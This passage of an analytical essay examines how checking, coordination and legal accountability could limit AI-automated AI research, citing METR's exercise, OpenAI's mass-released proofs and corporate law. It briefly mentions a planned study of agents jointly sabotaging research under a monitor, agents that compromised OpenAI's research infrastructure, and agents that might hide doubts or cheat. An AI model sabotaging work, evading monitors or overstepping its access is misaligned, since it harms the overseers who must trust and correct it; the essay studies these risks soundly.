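Shared infrastructure therefore forces some coordination on any lab that trains such a model, but that doesn't make coordination the bottleneck. Ai2's budgets leave people with little to negotiate, but its researchers are still short of GPUs. An AI-native lab could easily end up in the same position, where coordination takes very little effort but the queue for GPUs is long.

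## Why checking results can limit speed

Even a lab with short queues would have to check which of its agents' results were right. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for the work and two for checking. If agents do the work ten times as fast and checking takes as long as before, the project takes 2.8 days, and checking goes from 20% of the time to 71%. By Amdahl's law, faster agents could never make the project more than five times as fast. OpenAI thinks its overall progress probably won't keep up with its gains in coding and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

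A lab can also avoid delays by checking each result less. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if a researcher produces k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, each manuscript gets about 1/k as much checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will usually accept less checking, because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of having people check it. This gives them a strong incentive to use unverified work. A lab that did so would look fast until it had to trace a disappointing model back to an error made months earlier.

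There is little evidence on how much time checking takes. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites a survey of scientists who save time with AI, in which 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Most therefore kept at least three quarters of the time they saved, though they may not have checked enough. The length of an output is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

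A researcher working alone would also have to check results, so not all of the time spent checking is due to coordination. Coordination adds a delay when a worker has to wait for somebody else's check, for example when a team can't put its data filter into the core training run until another team has confirmed the gain.

### Three kinds of checking

How much of the checking agents can take over depends on what they are checking. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) distinguishes verifying a claim from judging its value, because the two need different evidence. Verification also involves checking both whether work matches its specification and whether it is what people wanted, since work can pass the first check and fail the second.

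| Kind of checking | A mathematical proof | A new data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against a specification | Does every step follow? | Does the code remove the documents it should? |
| Checking the specification | Is this the theorem people meant? | Do higher scores on these evaluations mean a better model? |
| Judging importance | Is the theorem worth knowing? | Does the gain deserve a place in the core training run? |

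Computers are best at checking results against a specification, but these checks are only as good as the tests. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, reports that AI-written code often runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm.

Checking the specification is harder because people often don't know what they want until they see it. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 and asking for an app that earns $100,000 a year. Anyone can check the revenue, but the owner may realize only after seeing the app that they don't want one that is legally dubious or will collapse after six months.

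People usually still judge how important a result is. In *Agent-Native Research Artifacts*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) designed a format for research records that agents can read, run and audit. They automated the objective checks and left "significance & taste" to humans. That was a design choice, so it doesn't show that agents would judge importance badly. Testing whether they would is hard, because a result's importance may not become clear for years.

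### METR's exercise with imaginary agents

In March 2026, METR described a two-hour game in which its staff explored how they would spend their time if agents did nearly all of the execution. Kwa, who ran the game, had a manager and two researchers play themselves, with their real priorities but imaginary agents. These agents would succeed half the time at tasks that have a clear test of success and take a person about 200 hours, and 80% of the time at work that takes a person 40 hours. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the real models of February 2026, which had a 50% success rate at tasks of about 12 hours. METR expected agents like the imaginary ones to exist within 12 to 18 months.

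Each turn covered half a simulated day. The players held a five-minute meeting, then spent ten minutes filling in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did in each simulated hour. When a task had no clear test of success, Kwa decided how well the agents had done. The players completed four turns.

Most of them thought they had done one to two weeks of work in those two days, which would be about three to five times their normal pace. Kwa calculated that if a 17-fold increase in time horizon gives a threefold speedup, speed is proportional to roughly the 0.39 power of the horizon. Doubling the horizon would then make the work about 31% faster.

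The agents built things as soon as a player thought of them. When a task was well within the agents' abilities, the players spent their time understanding the results, and when it was near the limit, they spent it checking the work. On the second day, one researcher was fully occupied with understanding what the other players' agents had built. Choosing what to do also became harder, because ideas took so little effort to try that it made sense to pursue three at once, and the players then had to keep track of all three. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only if someone had left them a suitable task with a well-defined measure of success.

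Kwa also drew up a timeline for a future METR project, a study of whether several agents could sabotage research together while a monitor watched them. The project would take about 42 days and need about eight hours of agents' work, not counting the time to run the evaluations. The steps that agents do alone take one to three hours each, so they don't appear below.

| Days | What happens | What the time goes on |
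|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A researcher designs the study | Human work |
| 3–4 | METR's head gives provisional approval | Review |
| 5–14 | Models undergo fine-tuning while METR waits for access to an unreleased model | Serial time |
| 15–16 | The remaining evaluations run | Serial time |
| 17–18 | A researcher reads what the models did | Checking |
| 19–20 | The researcher and an agent write the report | Human work |
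| 21–25 | METR's leaders review it | Review |
| 26–39 | The lab that supplied the unreleased model reviews it | Review |
| 40–42 | METR reviews it again | Review |

The three reviews at the end take 22 of the project's 42 days, so the project would go about twice as fast if the reviewers answered at once. Serial time accounts for another 12 days. Speeding up the fine-tuning alone wouldn't reduce it, because METR would still need ten days to get access to the unreleased model. Contractors also spend six days checking a sample of the models' work, which is expensive but doesn't delay the project because it happens during the same ten days.

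Fourteen of the 22 review days are spent waiting for an outside lab. A frontier lab that studied its own model would avoid that wait, leaving eight days of internal review. For much of that time, the report would presumably be waiting for someone to read it, so this part of the delay looks very much like a result of relying on people.

An organization can also finish projects often even if each one is slow. Kwa expects researchers to run several projects at once, with agents keeping them informed about each. Someone with six 42-day projects under way would finish one a week on average. But METR's leaders would then have six times as many reports to review, so their attention might become the limit instead of the length of each review.

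Tom Cunningham, one of the players, also expected to run short of feedback from other people, but thought agents could ease the shortage by predicting that feedback. With each draft, an agent could give its best guesses at what particular reviewers would say and at the results of surveys and benchmarks. The author would keep revising, and send the draft out only when real feedback would be most informative.

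In the 42-day project, good predictions might make the second internal review unnecessary and save three days. They could save all eight days of late internal review if METR trusted them enough. But reviewers are most valuable when they notice something nobody expected, which is what an agent is least likely to predict. Predicting a benchmark result can help METR decide whether to run the benchmark, but METR couldn't publish the prediction as a finding.

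The exercise is weak evidence. No agent did any work, the game master settled the doubtful cases, and the speedup is the players' guess about their own productivity, which Kwa warns optimism may have inflated. The 42-day timeline was Kwa's illustration, not an outcome of the game. METR also studies models instead of training them, so the waits in a frontier lab would be different. The most credible finding is that people who knew the work well had trouble keeping up with their agents after one simulated day. A lab could check this by recording how long finished work goes unread.

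### The Novelty Bottleneck

METR's players described what it might be like to run short of attention. Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck*, also from March 2026, tries to say how the demand for attention grows with the size of a project. Apart from the team-size formula described earlier, it has a simpler equation for one person working with agents:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

H is human effort and E is the number of decisions in the project. ν is the fraction of decisions that are novel, meaning the person has to specify what they want because the agent can't reliably predict it. The other terms are the human effort per decision spent on verifying the agent's work (c_v), correcting its errors (c_c) and dividing the project into pieces (c_d).

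If 10% of decisions are novel and the other terms in the brackets add up to 0.1, a project with 1,000 decisions needs 200 units of human effort, and one with 10,000 needs 2,000. Better agents lower these terms, perhaps by a lot, but a project twice as large still needs twice the effort. Liang predicts that human effort grows in proportion to the project until every term reaches zero, at which point the person needs only to state the goal.

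The result follows almost entirely from an assumption, as Liang acknowledges. If decisions take a fixed amount of effort on average and a constant fraction of them is novel, total effort must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang's simulations agree with the prediction, but they aren't independent evidence for it because they use the same assumptions.

If the assumption fails, Liang thinks the most likely reason is that agents learn during a project, so one answer from a person settles many later decisions. If the fraction of decisions that are novel fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, the effort of specifying what the person wants would grow only with the logarithm of the project's size. Going from 1,000 decisions to 10,000 would then add about as much of that effort as going from 100 to 1,000.

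Checking doesn't have to grow with output. A lab needs a random sample of about 400 items to estimate the error rate in a batch of agents' work to within about five percentage points, whether the batch has 10,000 items or a million. Sampling won't find one fatal bug, but it shows whether the batch needs closer attention. People can also ignore most of what agents throw away. Liu and colleagues report that on one set of AI research tasks, 90.2% of agents' effort went into dead ends that they discarded. Those tasks have clear scores, so the agents could tell which attempts had failed.

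Liang allows for automatic checking in another version of the formula, where v is the degree to which a computer can check the work:

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

If 30% of decisions are novel, human effort per decision falls from 0.37 when a computer can check nothing to 0.08 when it can check everything. The constants are illustrative, but cutting effort more than fourfold would matter a great deal to a lab even if effort still grew in proportion to the work.

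I also think Liang underestimates how quickly better agents would reduce the need for supervision. Suppose a person must check often enough that each stretch of work between checks has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. By Liang's formula, an agent that gets 95% of steps right needs a check every four steps. At 99% it needs one every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. Each extra nine of reliability therefore makes checks about ten times rarer. Liang concludes that checks become rarer only slowly, because each nine takes about as much engineering as the last, but a tenfold reduction is a large improvement for the same amount of engineering.

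For now, the proportional model may describe reasonably well labs where, as Udinmwen reported, agents finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. It describes a lab designed around agents less well, because such a lab would try to change the terms that Liang holds fixed.

### Where a computer can check the answer

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made scientific ideas easy to generate, but validating them is still slow. Mathematics is the main exception it discusses, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment.

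On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open mathematical problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

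OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

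So even in mathematics, production had got ahead of checking. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results, each with a Lean certificate. OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts before all of them had formal proofs and promised more proofs later. This fits the prediction that scarce checking leads to unverified releases rather than delays. Publishing early was probably reasonable, because OpenAI could withdraw a faulty manuscript in a day and lose little. A lab can't so easily undo a faulty improvement that it discovers midway through its core training run.

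Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but somebody still has to check the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

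Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. For one problem in commutative algebra, open since 1960, the code proved an impressive corollary but not the main theorem. Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining proofs would fail, but noted that nobody had yet run all the tests.

The effort needed to check a formal statement varies widely. Leech and colleagues note that the statement of the release's main result on the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended claim. By contrast, the statement in the company Axiom's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the unusual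 groups defined there. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

Agents are making formal proofs much easier to produce. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own results. Machine checking also removes some coordination. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean lets mathematicians work with people they have never met, because they no longer have to trust each other's proofs.

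People who formalize mathematics together still have to agree on definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization if people coordinate the effort, but warn that doing it badly in a rush could cause lasting damage. Similarly, if the agents of ten teams in a lab could prove that their code met its specification, the teams could stop reviewing each other's code, but they would have to take more care over the specifications they shared.

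Judging importance also remains slow. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing agent, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Alex Davies, a colleague, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions are worth pursuing. This backlog might not slow a fully automated lab much, because agents can build on a correct theorem that no person has understood, provided they can tell which theorems are useful.

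### Where only an experiment will do

In most sciences, ideas have to be tested in the physical world. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist suggested five explanations in two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Having that suggestion at the start could have saved years, but the team would still have needed experiments to find out whether it was right.

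AI research falls somewhere between biology and mathematics in how easily its results can be checked. Its experiments run entirely on computers, so a lab doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, but a training run gives a noisy measurement rather than a proof.

Suppose a model's score on an evaluation varies by a standard deviation of one point when the model is retrained from different random starting points. A new data filter raises the average score by half a point. For that gain to equal two standard errors, the lab needs about 32 runs with the filter and 32 without it. For a gain of a quarter of a point, it needs about 128 of each. No lab can repeat a core training run 32 times, so it has to rely on small models, related evaluations and judgement.

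Having more ideas to test makes this worse if their average quality falls. Suppose people propose 100 changes, 20 of which help, and a trial detects 80% of the real improvements but also passes 5% of the rest. Then 16 real improvements and four false ones pass. If agents instead propose 1,000 changes, 40 of which help, then 32 real improvements and 48 false ones pass, so most of the changes that pass don't help. A second trial of those 80 would leave about 26 real improvements and two false ones. The lab ends up with about 10 more real improvements than before, but it has run nearly 11 times as many trials.

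It would help if agents could recognize good ideas before testing them. *AI for Auto-Research* cites evidence that this is difficult because AI-generated ideas can look novel and well motivated but lose more of their apparent value than human ideas do once someone carries them out.

Labs also have to agree on what counts as better. A filter might raise scores in coding and lower them in conversation, and extra runs wouldn't settle which matters more. Two teams with different evaluations could both be right that their own change is an improvement. Shared goals would remove the rivalry between teams, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh one ability against the other.

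Some AI research is much closer to mathematics because its results are easy to check. If an agent rewrites a program so that it trains the same model in half the time, the lab can compare the outputs and time both versions. Agents should make especially fast progress on such work, and a lab might shift effort towards it. The overall speedup could then be larger than the average across today's tasks, until the lab runs out of easily checked improvements.

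Better records can also make experiments easier to check. Liu and colleagues found that research papers fully specified only 45.4% of what an agent needed to reproduce the work. When agents had a structured record with the code, settings and failed attempts, their success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The gain is modest, but it comes directly from designing procedures for agents and would apply every time one agent checked another's experiment.

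### Whether agents can check agents

One reply to these worries is that agents can check results too. If they got faster at checking and producing equally, checking would take the same share of the time as before. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's Aletheia already has one part that writes a proof and another that reads it in ordinary language and sends back any flaws. In a February 2026 challenge, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result.

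Agents would be especially useful for reducing the delays in METR's imaginary project. An AI reviewer could read a report as soon as it was ready, and the lab could run as many reviewers as it had chips for. *Managing Verification Debt* cautions that more capable models also produce larger amounts of interconnected material to check, and take researchers into fields they know less well. But these problems mostly affect people. An AI reviewer that improves as fast as the authors may have no trouble keeping up.

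The more serious difficulty is that copies of the same AI model can make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If three reviewers made independent mistakes, only one flaw in 1,000 would get past all of them. But if half of the flaws each reviewer misses are missed by every copy of the model, about 5% of all flaws would get through, fifty times as many, even with a thousand reviewers.

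Lean's developers faced a version of this problem in 2026, when AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel, the small program that Lean relies on to approve every proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the solution, which is to check each proof with several kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision. A version in another programming language guards against faults in the software that con-leche runs on, because the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

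A lab can assign several models to check a result, but it can't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Giving the reviewer different evidence is more reliable. An agent that trains a fresh model on new data could discover a wrong assumption that every reader of the original analysis had accepted. That check requires chips and training steps that must run in sequence, so agents can't make it as fast as reading.

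Reviewers also depend on what authors tell them. Achim models peer review in which researchers know the quality of their work but the editor doesn't. Ambitious projects are a sign of quality as long as they are hard to imitate. When AI makes them easy, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak work and become less willing to review. Beyond a certain point, making research easier no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and can reduce it. This doesn't happen in the model if the editor can observe quality directly.

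The harm in Achim's model comes from authors who hide how weak their work is. Agents that shared the lab's goals would report their doubts, and the lab could then focus its checking where it was most needed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, similarly gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. But Google DeepMind says that nobody has worked out how to do this reliably for open-ended scientific reasoning, and agents that learn to cheat from each other might also hide their doubts.

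A lab could plant known errors in code, analyses and experiment reports, and measure how many its AI reviewers catch. It could also test whether copies of one model miss the same errors more often than different models do. The results would overstate how well the reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but they would help the lab decide which work agents could approve by themselves, except where the law requires human review.

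## Why someone must answer for a lab's decisions

Even if a lab's AI reviewers caught every planted error, somebody would still have to decide what to do with the correct results. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have dangerous cyber abilities. Better tests could have shown exactly what Astra could do, but people would still have had to decide whether to keep training it, whom to let use it, and who should pay if someone used it to break into a hospital's computers.

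Those questions concern accountability, an identifiable party's duty to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Accountability and verification can each exist without the other. An executive who approves a release without reading the safety report is accountable for unverified work, while a proof that Lean has checked is verified even if nobody will answer for it. In an older policy paper, Microsoft called accountability the bedrock of its AI principles and described two parts of it: people oversee the machines, and the people who design and operate them answer to everyone else. Agents could do much of the overseeing, but it is harder to see how they could answer for decisions, since an agent has no money or career to lose.

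The argument that this will keep people involved in research runs as follows.

1. Large training runs and releases can harm people outside the lab.
2. The law, the lab's owners and its customers therefore want an identifiable party to answer for them.
3. That party needs time and information to decide well.
4. So some coordination with people remains, however capable the agents become.

### How many decisions put others at risk

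Most decisions in a lab put no outsider at risk. If a small trial of a data filter goes wrong, the lab loses some chip time. A core training run or a release can do far more damage, but a lab makes few such decisions in a year. The need for someone to answer for harm to outsiders is therefore no reason to have a person approve every experiment.

Agents blur the boundary between routine and risky work, because one with broad access can cause trouble during a routine task. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (a model doing what people intend) throughout training, so someone will probably have to decide more often whether to continue.

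A model used only inside a lab can also matter to outsiders, because it helps to build the models that the lab releases. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer argues that labs don't understand alignment well enough to let AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. If Kaplan is right, someone must answer for the direction of an automated research programme as well as for its products.

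### What the law requires

The laws written for frontier AI put their duties on companies. These are the main ones for the largest labs.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
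| The European Union's AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate and secure models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

California's law comes closest to regulating how a lab makes decisions. A company's plan must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use one extensively internally. But the law doesn't require a person to do the reviewing. Agents could write the plan, run the evaluations and draft an incident report well within 24 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes further by committing companies to assign responsibility for systemic risks at every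 level of the organization, including the board.

The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it could exclude an equally capable model that a lab trained with fewer operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than a tenth of that amount.

Congress had passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Either could make a lab wait for someone outside it, and reorganizing the lab would not remove that wait.

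OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a board in charge of each company and requires every director to be a natural person. A board can have a single member, so the law requires at least one human director.

That human can't sign off on decisions without reviewing them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. A court could easily expect an AI lab's board to have such a system for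 the safety of its models.

These cases support the claim that an accountable party needs time and information, but not much of either. A board that reads for two days and questions its staff for another has done far more than Trans Union's board did. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. It protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and outside experts, but the statute describes those experts as persons. A director who relied on an AI agent alone might not get the same protection, which is a reason to keep a few human experts between the agents and the board.

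Customers and owners also want someone to answer for a lab's decisions, regardless of how many people work there. A hospital that buys an AI system wants a company it can sue if the system fails, and shareholders want directors they can vote out.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders also need information to hold a lab to account, and collecting it takes effort from both them and the lab. METR negotiated unusual terms for its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it was.

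Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. This should make Anthropic easier to hold to account. It would also give the company a new group of people who need access and explanations, even if agents did all of its research.

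### Which decisions labs keep for people

OpenAI says that, as of September 2026, people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It didn't promise that people would keep these roles. It committed more firmly to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't safeguard, but OpenAI itself decides when that is the case.

People also keep some much smaller decisions lower in the organization. The Rundown AI describes an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer has only that question to answer, presumably with the test results at hand. If the engineer needs five minutes to decide but is asleep for eight hours, the pipeline waits almost a hundred times as long as the decision takes.

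A lab can avoid that wait by deciding in advance which changes need a person's approval. Human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product that reduces the need for this review. One agent reviews each proposed change to the code, and a second fixes the problems but is designed not to approve anything. A third applies a policy the team wrote. Claude approves routine changes alone if the policy allows it, while other changes still need a person. The team therefore makes its decision about routine changes when it writes the policy, and whoever writes the policy in effect answers for every change it allows.

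Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many changes in September as in June, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reversed 20, doubling the merges and cutting the reversed share by 40% would give 2,000 changes and 24 reversals. Each change would be more reliable, but slightly more mistakes would get through in total. The team uses Claude's review as one layer among several, so the figures don't show what would happen if it were the only one. They are still fairly good evidence that agents can do much of a lab's approving without an obvious loss of quality.

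Microsoft wants to build some limits into its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model would have to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). In a lab that ran on such models, an agent that met a forbidden step would stop, and the work would wait until someone changed the rule or the plan. How often this happened would depend on how well people had written the rules.

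### Authors who must explain their papers

Academic conferences have had to decide what it means to answer for work an AI may have done. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted the strictest rules for its 2027 meeting. Its *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI if they disclose any substantial use, but every listed author must be human and is fully responsible for the paper. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.

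Each paper also needs a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes by an author who is visible on screen, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. STOC 2027's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merit.

The rule tests whether speakers can explain their papers. STOC 2027's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them, and that the committee doesn't want speakers who can't answer basic questions. A correct, computer-checked proof could therefore fail if nobody can explain it.

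This takes much more time than a signature. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list, STOC 2027's *Submissions*, shows 1,665. Watching every talk once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Better AI can't shorten the talks, and the limit of five papers per author ties the number of submissions to the number of people willing to vouch for them. A lab that required the same understanding for every improvement in its core training run would face a similar limit.

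But a lab may not share STOC's reason for its rule. A conference exists partly so that people can learn from each other, whereas a lab could be content with an improvement that works but that no employee can explain. STOC's committee also calls its rules experiments, and FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, has already relaxed one of its rules. It banned AI-generated text for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). But it still holds human authors fully responsible for their papers and doesn't let an AI be an author.

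### How few people might be enough

If accountability needs only one person, it may need no coordination between people, since a single worker forms no pairs in Brooks's formula. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Person Laboratory Should Be a First-Class Unit of Evaluation*, argue that parts of AI research are moving in this direction. Their one-person laboratory is a set of agents, tools, records and rules that runs the whole research process under one responsible human. They think it can make work faster and also make responsibility clearer, because when many people work on a result, it can be hard to find out who cleaned the data or left out a failed experiment.

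He and colleagues propose that such a laboratory should publish a claim only if

Req = 1, Evid ≥ α, Replay ≥ β, Disc = 1 and Gate = 1

Req records whether the file on the claim is complete. Evid is the share of required checks that the claim passes, and Replay is the share of repeat runs that come close enough to the reported result. Disc records whether the laboratory has disclosed human interventions and unresolved problems. Gate is the decision to release. The thresholds α and β are placeholders for values to be set by researchers in each field.

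The formula separates verification from the release decision, so a claim that passes every check and repeat run is still not released while Gate is zero. Agents could do nearly all the work behind the other four terms. The responsible person would then set the rules for the gate and decide the hard cases.

He and colleagues think one-person laboratories suit digital work that is cheap to repeat and does limited harm when it fails. Where a failure could seriously harm others, they want teams, facilities or formal oversight to govern the release, and this surely applies to releasing a frontier model. They also say a laboratory doesn't count as one-person if it depends on hidden operators or repair teams. Their position paper doesn't measure how much faster or better such laboratories are, and they know of no public system that fully meets their standard.

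A person can also be present without deciding much. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines companies that automate their management during the 2030s. By 2041 all but two small countries still require human directors, but the directors increasingly have AI systems do much or all of their work. Though not a forecast, the story shows how the rule could lose most of its effect without anyone breaking it. The same could happen gradually in a real lab if each good recommendation from an AI made the director a little less inclined to read the next one.

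Approval that has been reduced to one signature takes almost none of a lab's labour, but like checking, it can take up a larger share of the schedule as agents speed up everything else. Suppose a lab's leaders take two weeks to decide on each new model. If they are deciding only whether to release it publicly, the delay hardly affects research, because the lab can start on the next model in the meantime. If they must also approve the model before the lab's own researchers and agents use it, the next round of research has to start with the old model. How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is. So rules about internal use, like the one in California's law, could affect the speed of automated research more than rules about release.

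Competition gives labs a reason to cut those two weeks. A lab that takes two days gains 12 days on a rival in every cycle, and an accident that hasn't happened yet is easy to discount. This pressure varies between labs. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that the company's real advantage is its hundreds of millions of users, who are unlikely to leave. If she is right, OpenAI would lose little by releasing a model a few weeks late.

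Labs could also agree to wait. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's Pachocki for common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If rivals kept the promise, labs would have less incentive to hurry. But text prediction at that stage doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses. The labs would also have to agree on the limits and check on each other, which would require more coordination between people.

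Accountability is a social choice, unlike the chip shortage or the length of an experiment. Legislatures have already created artificial legal parties in the form of companies, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. They could also let an AI system sit on a board, or accept an insurance policy in place of a responsible person. In the fictional history, two countries drop the human board, but the United States and the EU tighten the law after scandals in 2036, making providers of management software liable when it helps a client break the law. Some firms then turn to small providers that go bankrupt when a client is caught, so the responsible party can be identified but can't bear the consequences.

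Legislatures could require more human approval or less, and a serious accident would probably push them towards more. For the next few years, at least one person will almost certainly have to answer for what a frontier lab does. The law doesn't specify how many others that person has to consult, and a lab designed around agents could make the number very small.

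## What each view implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research cover three things: when agents can do the research tasks, when a lab can run mostly on agents, and how fast progress goes after that. Coordination has little effect on when agents can do the tasks, but it matters a good deal for the other two forecasts. Even so, a lab that needed only one person's approval could still be years away from running mostly on agents if the agents weren't good enough at research.

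### What forecasters are predicting

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three forecasters work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

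Their favourite method extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. In a simple version, Kokotajlo starts from a speedup of 2x, assumes the gain above 1x doubles every five months, and takes 20x as the point where coding no longer needs people. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. Coordination affects this date mainly through how quickly a lab can build better agents.

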